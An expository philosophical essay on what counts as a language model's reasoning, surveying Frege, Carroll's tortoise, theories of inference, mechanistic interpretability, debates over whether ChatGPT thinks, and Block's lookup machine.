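# What counts as a model's reasoning, and whether interpretability can find it

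## What people mean by a model's reasoning

A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Engineers train it to continue text. Researchers and companies routinely say that these models reason. Interpretability research studies what happens inside trained networks, and it appeals to people partly because it might let them find a model's reasoning and check it. Whether anyone can do that depends on what "reasoning" means, and people use the word for at least four different things, often in the same conversation.

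A person who reads that all whales are mammals and that Moby is a whale concludes that Moby is a mammal. A logic program stores the first premise as a rule and the second as a fact. When asked whether Moby is a mammal, it substitutes "Moby" for the variable in the rule and prints "true". A language model receives the premises as text, followed by the words "So Moby is a", performs billions of multiplications and outputs "mammal". Did all three do the same reasoning? They reached the same conclusion from the same premises, but the processes in the brain, the logic program and the network were very different.

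### Four uses of the word

Sometimes "reasoning" means an argument, which consists of premises, a conclusion and the relation between them. An argument is valid or invalid whether or not anyone ever thinks it through.

Sometimes "reasoning" means a process that takes place in a head or a machine over time. Harman (1984) warned against confusing this process with an argument. On his account, reasoning is a procedure for changing one's beliefs, and it can remove beliefs as well as add them. Suppose someone who accepts both premises about Moby looks closely at the animal and decides it is not a mammal. Her three beliefs cannot all be true, but logic does not determine which one she should drop. Working that out is also reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* similarly distinguishes a logic, which specifies which propositions follow from which, from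 reasoning, a connected, usually goal-directed process of forming and revising beliefs and other attitudes.

With language models, a third use has become common, in which "reasoning" refers to a piece of text. Developers train the most advanced models to write at some length before they answer, and call this text a chain of thought or a reasoning trace. In the fourth use, "reasoning" refers to a general ability. When a company announces that its new model is better at reasoning, for example, it means that the model scores higher on mathematics and logic problems. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, the philosophers Millière and Buckner (2026) caution that such scores measure performance, which is only defeasible evidence of the underlying competence. The test items may have been in the model's training data, or the model may exploit superficial regularities in them.

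A model can print the whale argument flawlessly even when something else determined its answer (researchers discuss this as the faithfulness of the text), and it can give the right answer without printing any argument. So when an engineer says we can now read a model's reasoning and a sceptic replies that the model does no reasoning, both may well be right, because the engineer means the printed text and the sceptic means the process that produced the answer.

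### Rules and mechanisms

The four uses raise an underlying question about how to individuate reasoning, that is, what makes two pieces of reasoning the same or different. There are two main answers. A rule-based notion identifies reasoning by its premises, its conclusion and the rules that make the step between them correct or incorrect. A mechanism-based notion identifies it by the physical or computational process that produces the conclusion. The person, the logic program and the language model did the same reasoning on the rule-based notion, or could have, but they almost certainly did not on the mechanism-based one.

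The rule-based notion explains how we can criticize an argument even when every line is true. Suppose the whale argument is reversed to say that all whales are mammals and Moby is a mammal, so Moby is a whale. Each line is true of our Moby, but the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, which would also be true if Moby were a dog. We can see this without knowing anything about neurons or chips, just as a teacher can mark a proof without examining the pupil's brain. Under this notion, a pupil and a computer can also carry out the same proof, even centuries apart.

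The mechanism-based notion is attractive because anyone who wants to predict a model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, or repair its mistakes, has to know which process produces its answers. The original whale argument shows why. A language model's training text must say many times that whales are mammals, so the model might output "mammal" without using the first premise, much as a person might answer from memory without reading the question. If the premise is changed to "All whales are fish", a model that works from the premises should answer that Moby is a fish, while one that relies on memory might still answer "mammal".

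Neither notion settles how finely to distinguish one case from another. A textbook might derive "Moby is a mammal" from "all whales are mammals" and "Moby is a whale" by first inferring "if Moby is a whale, Moby is a mammal" and then applying modus ponens (from "if A then B" and A, infer B). Some theorem provers instead assume that Moby is not a mammal and derive a contradiction. The premises and conclusion are the same but the rules differ, so even someone who tells pieces of reasoning apart by their rules has to decide whether this is one piece of reasoning or two. The same problem arises for mechanisms. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that the firing of a neuron is a simple activity at one level of description and, at the next level down, a mechanism with ion channels that open and close. Two brains that share a mechanism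 at a coarse level will differ at a finer one.

### Frege and the laws of truth

Much of the rule-based notion goes back to the German logician Gottlob Frege and his opposition to psychologism, the view that the laws of logic are psychological laws or rest on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychologism* (2007) places the height of the dispute in the German-speaking countries between 1890 and 1914. Supporters of psychologism had a plausible argument that logic belongs to psychology, since logic is the theory of judgements, concepts and inferences, and these are all mental things, which psychology studies. John Stuart Mill, whose *System of Logic* (1843) influenced both camps, held that even the principle of non-contradiction generalises from experience, specifically from the observation that belief and disbelief are mental states that exclude each other.

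Frege's reply, in the foreword to his *Grundgesetze der Arithmetik* (1893), depends on an ambiguity in the phrase "law of thought". A law can describe how things are or prescribe what to do. For Frege, the laws of logic are primarily descriptive, like those of geometry or physics, and they describe truth. They prescribe how to think only as any truth does: one ought to think in accordance with how things are. The laws of psychology describe the conditions under which people take a judgement to be true or accept an inference. Someone who bases rules on psychological laws can only tell people to keep thinking as they already do, which gives no standard for judging how they think. Frege called the laws of truth "boundary stones", meaning that our thought can go beyond them but cannot move them.

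Suppose a survey found that most people accept the reversed whale argument. On Frege's view, this would be an interesting fact about people, but the argument would still be invalid. Likewise, a table of the syllogisms a language model accepts shows which ones the model treats as valid, but we can't use it to determine which ones are valid.

That is a strong argument about validity, but it leaves open what has to happen in a person or a machine for them to draw a conclusion from premises. Two people can say the same three sentences about Moby in the same order, one inferring and the other reciting, and Frege's laws apply equally to both. Philosophers have tried to explain the difference, and some hold that the reasoner must take the premises to support the conclusion.

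### What happens inside a language model

Millière and Buckner explain the process without assuming any knowledge of programming. A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It converts each input token into a vector, a list of numbers, and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. At each layer, an operation called attention updates a token's vector with information from other tokens, giving more weight to the relevant ones. The vector at the end of "So Moby is a" can thus pick up information from "whale" several words back. After the last layer, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. A single run from input to probabilities is called a forward pass.

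A model's weights are easy to confuse with its activations. Training fixes the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The activations are the numbers the network computes while processing a particular input, so they vary with the text it is given.

A forward pass produces probabilities for the next token. To generate a sentence, software selects a token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A chain of thought is the text this loop produces before the final answer. Because each token becomes part of the input for later passes, the model can use the text as a scratchpad. This extends what the model can do, since some problems require more dependent steps than a single forward pass can perform.

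Developers first train a model to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. They then train it on examples of good answers and on people's rankings of its responses, and they train the most advanced models to write reasoning traces. Millière and Buckner object to the popular inference that because a model learned by predicting tokens, it only predicts tokens and therefore cannot reason. They call this the redescription fallacy. People who make this inference ignore the later training and mistake the training objective for a full description of the system.

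To find out what a trained model does, researchers look for mechanisms. A mechanism is an organised set of parts whose activities together produce a behaviour. In a network, the behaviour is usually success or failure at some task, and the part of the network causally responsible for it is called a circuit. Researchers look for circuits through causal interventions, in which they change an internal state and watch the output. They need to intervene because correlations don't show which information the network uses. For example, a simple classifier trained on the activations may detect whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural even if the network makes no use of that information. After "The keys to the cabinet", a competent model continues with "are". When experimenters erased the information about grammatical number from a model's activations, its verbs stopped agreeing reliably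 with their subjects, which is good evidence that the model had been using it.

One could try the same on the Moby example. Suppose a model answers "mammal" when the first premise is "All whales are mammals" and "fish" when it is "All whales are fish". The experimenter then copies the activations at the first premise from the second run into the first. If the answer changes to "fish", it depends on something in those activations. If it stays "mammal", the result is harder to interpret, because the relevant information may have reached the answer through activations that the experimenter didn't change.

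### Marr's levels and the quarrel over pattern matching

The usual attempt to connect rules and mechanisms comes from the vision researcher David Marr, who proposed in 1982 that explaining an information-processing machine means answering three separate questions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, restate them for neural networks. At the computational level, the question is what the machine computes and why that is the appropriate thing to compute. At the algorithmic level, it is which representations the machine uses and what procedure turns input into output. At the implementation level, it is what physically carries out that procedure.

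So the person, the logic program and the language model might share a computational description (each works out what follows about Moby) but differ in algorithm and implementation. Anyone can read the logic program's algorithm. The language model's implementation is fully known, since it consists of matrix multiplications on specialised chips, but its algorithm is mostly unknown. Different mechanisms can carry out the same function or rule, which philosophers call multiple realisability. One level down, different mechanisms can also run the same algorithm, and causal abstraction is a formal test of whether a given network runs a given algorithm.

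This is helpful, but Marr's top level is not quite Frege's realm of truth. A machine that regularly endorsed the reversed whale argument would also have an accurate computational-level description, but of a function that logicians would reject. We can call its output a mistake only if we specify which function the machine was supposed to compute.

Kelly's 2026 preprint *Beyond Pattern Matching* uses the levels to explain a confusion in arguments about language models. Kelly accepts the claim that the models are only pattern-matching engines as a fair description of the training objective, but objects that it leaves out the algorithm. In the same way, "gravity acting on water" is true of a river but explains nothing about the shape of its valley. Kelly distinguishes three competing pictures of language models: a sequence predictor, a bundle of circuits, and something close to a mind. Kelly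 argues that their defenders mostly agree about the facts and are describing different levels.

Kelly criticizes the label "pattern matching" and mentions reasoning only in passing, but the criticism applies to reasoning too. "It predicted the next token" and "it worked out what follows from the premises" can both be true of one forward pass, so the first neither refutes nor supports the second. Kelly is less convincing in treating next-token prediction as the settled answer at the computational level. If Millière and Buckner are right about the redescription fallacy, a model's training objective does not determine what the trained model computes when given a syllogism. Kelly proposes that language models are systems for "representational compression", but describes this as a candidate category for a theory that nobody has yet built.

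### What mechanistic interpretability sets out to explain

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of interpretability in which researchers look for circuits and work out what they compute. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define it as the search for explanations that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

"Model-level" restricts the subject to the neural network, which takes in tokens and returns probabilities for the next one. The system is the surrounding software that selects tokens, runs the loop and perhaps calls a search engine or a second model. Reading a chain of thought explains the system, so by this definition it falls outside mechanistic interpretability. Ayonrinde and Jaburi attribute the restriction to the history of the field, and they admit that it has a drawback, since people deal with whole systems and only systems act in the world.

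An ontic explanation refers to things that exist in the network, while an epistemic one may use convenient fictions that help a person predict what the network will do. A causal-mechanistic explanation follows every step of the process from input to output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast it with explanations that cite a statistical association, a purpose or a general law. An explanation is falsifiable if some possible experiment would count against it.

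In the Moby example, a qualifying explanation would identify which activations carried which information from the premises to the final position, and which parts of the network moved it there. It would also have to match the network's intermediate states, because getting the same answers is too weak a test. "The model said 'mammal' because that follows from the premises" does not qualify, because it cites a general law of logic and describes no chain of causes.

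Researchers disagree about whether there is a single correct explanation of this sort. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a trained network contains one ideal explanation of its behaviour, though they allow that the best version for a human reader depends on the reader's purposes and how much precision the reader wants. Williams and colleagues doubt that networks have one true decomposition. They point out that sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into simpler features, find more or fewer features depending on the experimenter's settings. This evidence is not decisive, because a crude tool would behave the same way on a network that did have one true decomposition. But if Williams and colleagues are right, whether two models share a mechanism depends partly on the level at which a researcher chooses to compare them.

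Williams and colleagues also insist on distinguishing the vehicle of a representation, which is the internal state that causes the model's behavior, from its content, which is what the state is about. Causal interventions act on vehicles, but validity is a relation between contents, such as that all whales are mammals. A researcher who reports that a circuit performed the whale inference therefore has to show both that certain activations caused the output and that those activations represented something about whales.

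## Carroll's tortoise and what makes a step an inference

Suppose someone believes that all whales are mammals and that Moby is a whale, and concludes that Moby is a mammal. Frege's laws determine whether her conclusion follows, but they don't explain what she did when she drew it. In *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), the Oxford mathematician Lewis Carroll showed why a third belief, that the premises imply the conclusion, can't fully explain how she got from the premises to the conclusion.

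### The dialogue

Achilles has just caught up with the Tortoise, who asks him to write down part of the first proof in Euclid. His notebook then contains two premises and a conclusion:

(A) Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.

(B) Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.

(Z) Those two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise points out that two kinds of reader might not accept the conclusion Z. The first accepts that Z follows from the premises A and B but doubts the premises, while the second accepts the premises but doubts that Z follows. The Tortoise asks Achilles to treat him as the second kind of reader and use logic to force him to accept Z.

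Achilles asks the Tortoise to grant C, the claim that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants it once Achilles has written it in the notebook. But this makes a new argument, from A, B and C to Z, and the Tortoise can still doubt that Z follows. So Achilles asks for D, the claim that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants D as well and still doesn't accept Z. When Achilles protests that logic would now take him by the throat, the Tortoise replies that anything logic tells him is worth writing down, and they add it as E. When the narrator passes by again some months later, the Tortoise has counted a thousand and one steps and expects several million more.

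If we rename C, D and E as $H_1$, $H_2$ and $H_3$, every later entry has the form

$H_{n+1} = (A \land B \land H_1 \land \dots \land H_n) \rightarrow Z$

where $\land$ means "and" and the arrow means "if … then". Each entry is true, and the Tortoise accepts every one. But each also creates a longer argument, with its own step from premises to conclusion, and the Tortoise treats that step as one more thing to write down. Z never arrives.

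Euclid's proof is still valid, since A and B entail Z without C. The problem is the idea that following a rule means holding another belief. Suppose a computer file contains the lines "all whales are mammals" and "Moby is a whale". Adding "if both lines above are true, Moby is a mammal" only gives the file a third line. To get the conclusion, we need a program that reads the file and acts on it, and the program doesn't have to appear in the file.

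Abeles and Moktefi (2017) write in an introduction to *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* that logicians replied immediately to a puzzle Carroll published in 1894, but that nobody answered the tortoise puzzle in his lifetime. It is now a classic, partly because philosophers still disagree about what in a person does the job that the program does.

### Boghossian and taking the premises to support the conclusion

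Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, starts with an example in which he wakes up and remembers that it rained last night. He knows that if it rained last night, the streets are wet, so he concludes that they are wet and chooses his shoes accordingly. The thought is quick and takes little effort, but it is conscious and something he does. Psychologists often divide thinking into an automatic System 1 and an effortful System 2. Boghossian places this kind of reasoning between them, calls it "System 1.5", and limits his account to reasoning at that level or above.

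His taking condition requires the thinker to take her premises to support her conclusion, and to draw the conclusion because of that. The condition separates inference from a sequence of thoughts in which one belief merely sets off another. It also explains why we hold people responsible for reasoning badly, because the thinker took the premises to be good enough and was wrong. Everyday speech provides some evidence for it too, since "Moby is a whale, so he's a mammal, though that doesn't follow" sounds incoherent in a way that an ordinary false statement does not.

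But if taking is a belief that the premises support the conclusion, that belief is Carroll's C. The thinker now has three beliefs, and the same condition requires her to take all three to support the conclusion. Calling the extra state an intuition or an appreciation rather than a premise doesn't help much. If the thinker must appreciate the link between premises and conclusion, it seems she must also appreciate how that appreciation bears on the conclusion.

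Taking might instead consist in following a rule, such as modus ponens. Wright (2012), replying to Boghossian, examines the regress this may lead to. If following a rule means understanding a general instruction and working out what it requires in the present case, then working that out is itself an inference, and we have explained inference by assuming it. Wright also discusses Boghossian's view of inference as a way of forming beliefs. That view seems too narrow, since a mathematician who assumes something in order to refute it draws conclusions from a premise she doesn't believe.

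Some philosophers keep the condition but hold that drawing the conclusion *is* representing the premises as supporting it, so no earlier state has to produce the conclusion. This blocks the regress, but the condition's phrase "because of that" then adds little, since the conclusion has nothing separate to depend on. *Inference Without the Taking Condition* goes further and argues that a person can infer without representing the support at all. Valaris, in *What Reasoning Might Be*, accepts that reasoning reflects the reasoner's take on the evidence but gives up the assumption that reasoning is rule-following.

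Boghossian's account is about what a person does, so a description of neurons or circuits would not by itself show that anyone satisfied it. But the cause of the person's belief also matters. Someone who takes the premises to support the conclusion, but believes the conclusion only because a friend told her, does not satisfy the account.

### Rules built into a mind

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2018), in *Inferential Transitions*, think Boghossian starts from too high-level a kind of reasoning. They describe a reader so absorbed in Descartes that she doesn't consciously notice the apartment door open and shut. A moment later she believes her roommate is home. The landlord is usually the one who opens the door at that hour, but she knows the landlord is abroad. Habit alone should have made her think the landlord was there, so she plausibly used her knowledge of the landlord's absence unconsciously.

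They call the basic kind of inference a bare inferential transition. A move from one mental state to another counts as one when it meets three conditions:

1. Both states are discursive, meaning that they have parts in the way a sentence does. "Bananas are often yellow" has a right way of dividing into words. One can cut a picture of a banana anywhere, and each piece still shows part of the scene.
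2. The architecture of the mind contains a rule that the first state fits, and whose output the second state fits, because of how their parts are arranged.
3. No intervening factor is responsible for the move.

For Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, inferences are content-independent computations. For example, the rule "if X is an adjective-noun, X is a noun" takes a thinker from "Bertha is a brown cow" to "Bertha is a cow", and would work the same way for a red barn. A system with a built-in routine that goes straight from "it is raining" to "the streets are wet" also follows a rule, but they don't count this as inference because the rule is specific to rain and streets.

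This answer to Carroll is much like the one about the program and the file. The rule is part of how the mind works, so the mind doesn't consult it as a premise. The mind can sometimes break the rule, as long as the rule would describe every relevant transition if there were no performance errors. To cover the more reflective cases that Boghossian is interested in, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum add a disposition to endorse the transition.

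They support the account with experiments. In one, people read "if p then q" for two and a half seconds. The experimenters then flashed p for a twentieth of a second, hidden between other images so that nobody consciously saw it. The flash made q easier to process. Flashing q instead did not make p easier to process, although the opening sentence had mentioned both. In another study, people were faster and more accurate at judging whether a conclusion followed from its premises than whether it was believable. When validity and believability conflicted, as in a valid argument that a feather is heavy, the conflict slowed judgements of believability but barely affected judgements of validity.

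The subliminal result is suggestive, but a one-way association might also explain it. Reading "if p then q" could create a temporary link from p to q but not from q to p. "Mango" brings "fruit" to mind more readily than "fruit" brings "mango", although Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum treat associations as ideally symmetrical. The feather study is harder to explain with a one-way association.

This account is the most specific in this section about the mechanism that inference requires. Two systems could give identical answers about every whale and cow, and yet only one of them might infer, because only one has states with the right structure and a rule that operates on that structure. A researcher could in principle look for both the states and the rule in a network's circuits.

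### Buckner's lioness

The philosopher Cameron Buckner proposed in 2019 that inference begins with judgements of similarity, which are simpler than rules of logic or beliefs about support. *How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) recounts his main example, a group of lions in the Selous Game Reserve, which seem unlikely to have such rules or beliefs. Lions don't usually hunt giraffes, whose kicks are dangerous. These lions learned that a giraffe stuck in a sandy riverbed can't kick, and a lioness there can treat the same animal as a threat in one setting and as prey in another.

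On Buckner's account, the lioness categorises the present scene as relevantly like earlier ones and acts on that. Buckner therefore treats inference as a refined form of association, whereas Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum distinguish the two sharply. The lioness doesn't need Carroll's C, because her experience has trained her to see the riverbed as safe, and seeing it that way already moves her to act. But if a storm has left the sand slightly too thin to trap the giraffe, her judgement will be a bad inference and the giraffe will kick her.

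This requires a mechanism that learns similarities and adjusts them to context, which neural networks are good at. The whale argument is harder for Buckner's account to explain. "All wugs are blickets, and this is a wug" supports "this is a blicket" even for someone who has never seen either word, and it is hard to see which earlier wugs the case resembles. Buckner could answer that it resembles other arguments of the same shape, but then the relevant similarity is logical form, and a mechanism sensitive to logical form begins to look like one that contains a rule. He describes the account as a lower bound, though, and it was mainly meant for choosing actions.

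### Commitments, entitlements and the trouble with regularities

Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom looked for the rule outside the individual. On their view, called inferentialism, a sentence gets its meaning from its place in a network of inferences, and people maintain the network by holding one another to it. Someone who asserts that Moby is a whale commits herself to his being a mammal and loses her entitlement to say he is a fish. Others may ask why she thinks he is a whale, and if she has no answer, they may stop treating her as entitled to that claim too.

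Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, explains that Brandom rejects two simpler accounts of rules. The first, regulism, holds that following a rule means consulting an explicit statement of it. But people can consult a statement correctly or incorrectly, so they need another rule for consulting it, which starts the same regress as in Carroll's story. The second, regularism, holds that a rule is just a pattern in what people do. Then nobody could regularly make a mistake, yet if a whole class regularly forgets to carry the one, its sums are still wrong. It is also hard to say which pattern a finite record of behaviour shows, a problem Saul Kripke pressed in the case of addition.

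For Brandom, the standard lies in the practice of treating each other's moves as correct or incorrect. On this view, once the Tortoise has accepted A and B, he is committed to Z whatever he says next, and other people can hold him to it. The commitment is like a promise, which binds the person who makes it even though she can still break it. Achilles's mistake was to expect logic to make the Tortoise believe Z.

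Inferentialists think mechanism has almost no bearing on meaning and commitment. Sambrotta (2023), in *If God Looked Into AIs, Would He Be Able To See There*, takes his title from Wittgenstein's remark that God could not have seen whom we were speaking of by looking into our minds. If Sambrotta is right, tracing every circuit in a language model would not be enough to tell whether it followed a rule of inference. We would also have to look at the model's place in a community.

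### Why "because" matters

Being committed to a conclusion is different from having drawn it. A juror might hear and understand conclusive evidence against a defendant, but vote to convict because she dislikes his face. Her verdict is correct and she has excellent reasons for it, but she didn't reach it for those reasons. If another juror asks why she voted that way, she may even sincerely cite the evidence. Epistemologists use the term "basing relation" for the link between a belief and the reasons for which someone actually holds it, and her verdict lacks that link to the evidence.

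In 1963 Donald Davidson gave the best-known argument for treating this link as causal. He was writing about action, and many philosophers at the time thought that a reason explains an action by making sense of it, which they distinguished from causal explanation. Davidson pointed out that a person can have a reason for an action, and perform that action, without acting for that reason. Someone may know that vegetables are healthy and want to be healthy, but eat vegetables only because she wants to please her parents. Both reasons make sense of what she does, but she acts on only one of them. Davidson argued that the best account of the "because" is that the reason she acted on caused her action. He took a reason to be a pair of mental states, an attitude in favour of some kind of action and a belief that the action is of that kind.

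A cause is still not enough, as Davidson later showed with the example of a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that loosening his grip would do it. This thought unnerves him so much that his hands shake and he lets go. His desire and belief would have justified letting go, and they caused him to do it, but he did not let go for that reason. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

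The same problem can arise with inference. Suppose a woman believes that all whales are mammals and that Moby is a whale. The second thought excites her so much that she knocks a book off the shelf, and it falls open at a page stating that Moby is a mammal. She believes it. Her premises are true, they entail her conclusion and they caused her to accept it, but she did not infer it from them.

The usual repair is to require that the premises cause the conclusion "in the right way", but that way is hard to specify. Boghossian's condition is that the causal route should run through the thinker's taking the premises to support the conclusion. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum offer another answer. Their second and third conditions exclude the woman's case because the arrangement of her thoughts had nothing to do with where the book fell open, and the book itself is an intervening factor. Their repair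 seems cleaner here, though "intervening factor" needs some care, because every physical process has intermediate steps.

Not everyone accepts the causal requirement. Keith Lehrer described a lawyer whose belief that his client is innocent comes from tarot cards. The lawyer later works out a sound argument for the client's innocence from the evidence and fully appreciates it, but only the cards keep him convinced. Lehrer held that the lawyer nonetheless knows his client is innocent. One can accept that the lawyer now has a good argument, and even that he knows, and still deny that he reached or keeps his belief through that argument, because the cards produced the belief and sustain it.

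A rule-based notion of reasoning therefore needs a causal condition when we use it to describe a particular thinker. Whether a conclusion follows from certain premises depends only on their contents, but a person infers it from them only if those premises helped cause her to reach it. This condition is much weaker than a full account of the mechanism, since a brain and a chip could both satisfy it, as could two brains that work differently.

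### Stoljar and Zhang on whether ChatGPT thinks

These disagreements carry over to language models almost unchanged. In *Why ChatGPT doesn't think*, Stoljar and Zhang (2024) argue that ChatGPT doesn't think. Their first premise is that if ChatGPT thinks, it is rational, because thinkers are by nature rational. Their second is that if ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational, because it doesn't respond correctly to its evidence. The argument is valid, because any claim that implies both another claim and its denial is false.

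Gottlieb and colleagues report that Stoljar and Zhang call a thinker "rational" if most of its inferences are correct, and an inference correct if the premise beliefs entail or confirm the conclusion. Stoljar and Zhang defend the second premise by arguing that ChatGPT's evidence only ever concerns patterns among tokens. It is a fact about words that the token "France" tends to appear near the token "Paris", and a thinker who moved from that fact to a belief about where Paris is would have confused words with things.

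That seems too quick. Facts about words can be evidence about the world. If every atlas prints "Paris" inside the outline of France, that is evidence that Paris is in France, and people who have never travelled learn their geography in much this way. Or the model's conclusions, like its evidence, might be about tokens. Then the evidence supports them, and the model is rational by the stated definition. Stoljar and Zhang allow for this and regard it as little comfort, but a model that thought only about tokens would still be thinking. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) attack the premise more directly in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, arguing that there is quite strong evidence that language models represent the world.

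Gottlieb and colleagues dispute the other premise, that ChatGPT is rational if it thinks. They argue that being irrational means making incorrect inferences, which are still inferences, and that inferring is a way of thinking. So if a model is irrational, it thinks. They note that a teacher who marks a pupil's inference wrong doesn't conclude that the pupil made none.

Each step is plausible, but the conclusion doesn't contradict the premise they are attacking. It can be true both that everything irrational thinks and that everything that thinks is rational, as long as nothing is irrational in the relevant sense of being wrong most of the time. Stoljar and Zhang could accept the first claim and say that a system whose supposed inferences always fail was never inferring. The pupil isn't a counterexample either, because she gets plenty of other inferences right.

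The same paper supports a better objection. On Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account, a mind could have a bad rule built in, such as affirming the consequent (from "if A then B" and B, infer A). A mind with only bad rules would infer constantly and almost always badly. If such a mind is possible, thinkers need not be rational. Stoljar and Zhang say that their premise holds only by and large and is not a necessary truth, but then they need a further reason to think language models are not exceptions.

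### Whether language models only associate

Gottlieb and colleagues argue that language models, if they think at all, only associate. To test for association, they ask what it takes to change a transition from one thought to another. Someone who was sick after eating lutefisk feels queasy at the smell. Telling her that the fish was fine until somebody poisoned it won't remove the feeling. Smelling it repeatedly without getting sick might (extinction), and so might pairing the smell with something pleasant (counterconditioning). By contrast, reasons can change an inference. Someone who learns that bananas are really red stops concluding that a banana must be yellow.

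Gottlieb and colleagues describe the main ways to change what a model does. If a model has only seen "colorless green ideas sleep furiously", it will follow "sleep" with "furiously". Further training on Wikipedia, where the pair is rare, gradually weakens the link, which they count as extinction. They call it counterconditioning when human raters give low scores to replies such as "that's a stupid question" and training makes those replies rarer. Engineers can also raise the temperature setting, which makes the choice of tokens more random. This alters every transition at once, much as an electrode in the brain might, so we can't learn anything about a particular transition from it.

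The remaining case is a model responding to what a user types. Given the pairs 1 and 3, 2 and 5, and 3 and 7, a model can continue with 4 and 9, apparently because it has picked up the rule y = 2x + 1 from the prompt. Gottlieb and colleagues admit that this doesn't look much like associative learning, but they deny that it is a response to reasons. They argue that a thinker has to believe a reason to act for it. A model's beliefs, if it has any, are presumably stored in its weights, which don't change during a conversation. They conclude that nothing a user types can become one of the model's reasons.

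This is the weakest part of their argument. At the start of the paper they count passing judgements as thoughts, alongside standing beliefs, and a passing judgement could consist in activations, which do change with every prompt. Someone with severe amnesia, who will forget the conversation within ten minutes, can still be told that all whales are fish for a game and conclude that Moby is a fish. Her long-term memory doesn't change, yet it would be odd to say that she only associated. A model that answers "fish" when the premise changes has at least passed the same outward test. That doesn't prove that it infers, since the new premise might have produced the answer by a deviant route.

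Gottlieb and colleagues also consider whether a prompt might work by directing the model's attention. They reply that attention is open to rational criticism only when an inference controls it, so we would already have to know that the model infers before we could count the prompt as a rational influence on those grounds. The reply is fair, but it leaves open whether the model infers, and it isn't evidence that the model works by association instead.

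They also cite research suggesting that transformers don't bind variables and are limited in how systematically they combine parts, which would make it hard for a model to satisfy Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's first two conditions. How far this research applies to a given trained model is an experimental question. But even a purely associative model might make inferences on Buckner's account, which treats inference as a sophisticated kind of association. The claim that models only associate therefore rules out reasoning only for someone who already thinks that association and inference are mutually exclusive.

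### Sambrotta's case and what an opponent can say

Sambrotta (2023) argues that today's models are not competent users of language, and his argument doesn't rely on any claim about their internal structure. He holds that understanding a sentence means mastering the rules for inferring to and from it, and that following a rule takes more than acting in line with it. People learn to follow rules through correction, praise and blame, which make sense only if the learner is responsible for what she says. He argues that we can't really punish or reward today's models because they can't suffer or enjoy anything. He allows that future systems might be competent users of language.

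In his 2026 commentary, Sambrotta adds that training fits a model to statistical norms about which words tend to occur together, and that these differ in kind from norms about what follows from what. In his view, a chatbot that states that Moby is a mammal, defends the claim and withdraws it under pressure is only simulating assertion, because there is nobody there to commit to the claim. He proposes calling such outputs "degenerate speech acts".

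An opponent can point to a tension between these claims. If rule-following doesn't depend on what happens inside a speaker, as the earlier paper argues, then a statistical mechanism can't disqualify a system from following rules. How the model was trained doesn't settle the question either, for the reason Millière and Buckner give when they warn against inferring a system's abilities from its training objective. An inferentialist should care about whether the system can take part in the practice. Marchettoni (2025) argues from Brandom's own theory that an AI system belongs among those who reason if it can play the game of giving and asking for reasons. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, think that Brandom's theory of meaning fits transformers rather well, and they find a normative element in training on human feedback.

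It also seems that a sanction doesn't have to hurt. People can penalise a speaker who keeps making false claims by no longer taking her word for things, and users can do the same to a chatbot. Sambrotta could reply that users are only playing along, as people do with a character in a story, and he cites accounts of chatbots as make-believe.

His position is stronger on who is committed to a claim. A person who says on Monday that Moby is a whale has to keep what she says on Tuesday consistent with it or take it back. But a chatbot that keeps no record between conversations may generate the claim on Monday and its denial on Tuesday with no revision in between, and another copy of the same model may already be generating the denial on Monday. Anyone who wants to hold the chatbot to its claim has to decide whether the claim belongs to the trained model, the copy that ran on Monday or the company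 that sells the chatbot.

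## Block's lookup machine and whether correct answers show reasoning

Most of the accounts of inference above require something to happen between the premises and the conclusion, but anyone who talks to a chatbot sees only its replies. The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that even a perfect record of sensible replies wouldn't guarantee that a machine reasons. His argument rests on an imaginary machine that holds conversations by looking up stored answers.

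### The machine

Block started from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Judges are easy to fool. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words and turning them into questions. His secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block therefore considered a definition that doesn't rely on a judge, under which a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. By "intelligent" he meant having thought or reason, so the definition covers reasoning.

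The number of conversations that people could type in an hour is enormous but finite, because English has a finite number of words. Block imagines a team of programmers who record on tape all those in which the second speaker always replies sensibly. To choose them, the programmers might ask themselves what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a remark, A, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second line, B. If the person then types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and prints the fourth line of one of them.

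Suppose she types that all whales are mammals and Moby is a whale, and asks what Moby is. The machine prints "a mammal". If she had typed that all whales are fish, it would have printed "a fish", because the programmers thought of that conversation too. So the machine passes the test of changing the premise.

Block says the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". It satisfies the definition, so the definition is wrong. The machine's replies could be as good as a thinking person's in every possible conversation, so its behaviour can't be what makes it unintelligent. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the internal process that produces it. He calls this view psychologism, but it is different from the psychologism Frege attacked, which was about the laws of logic.

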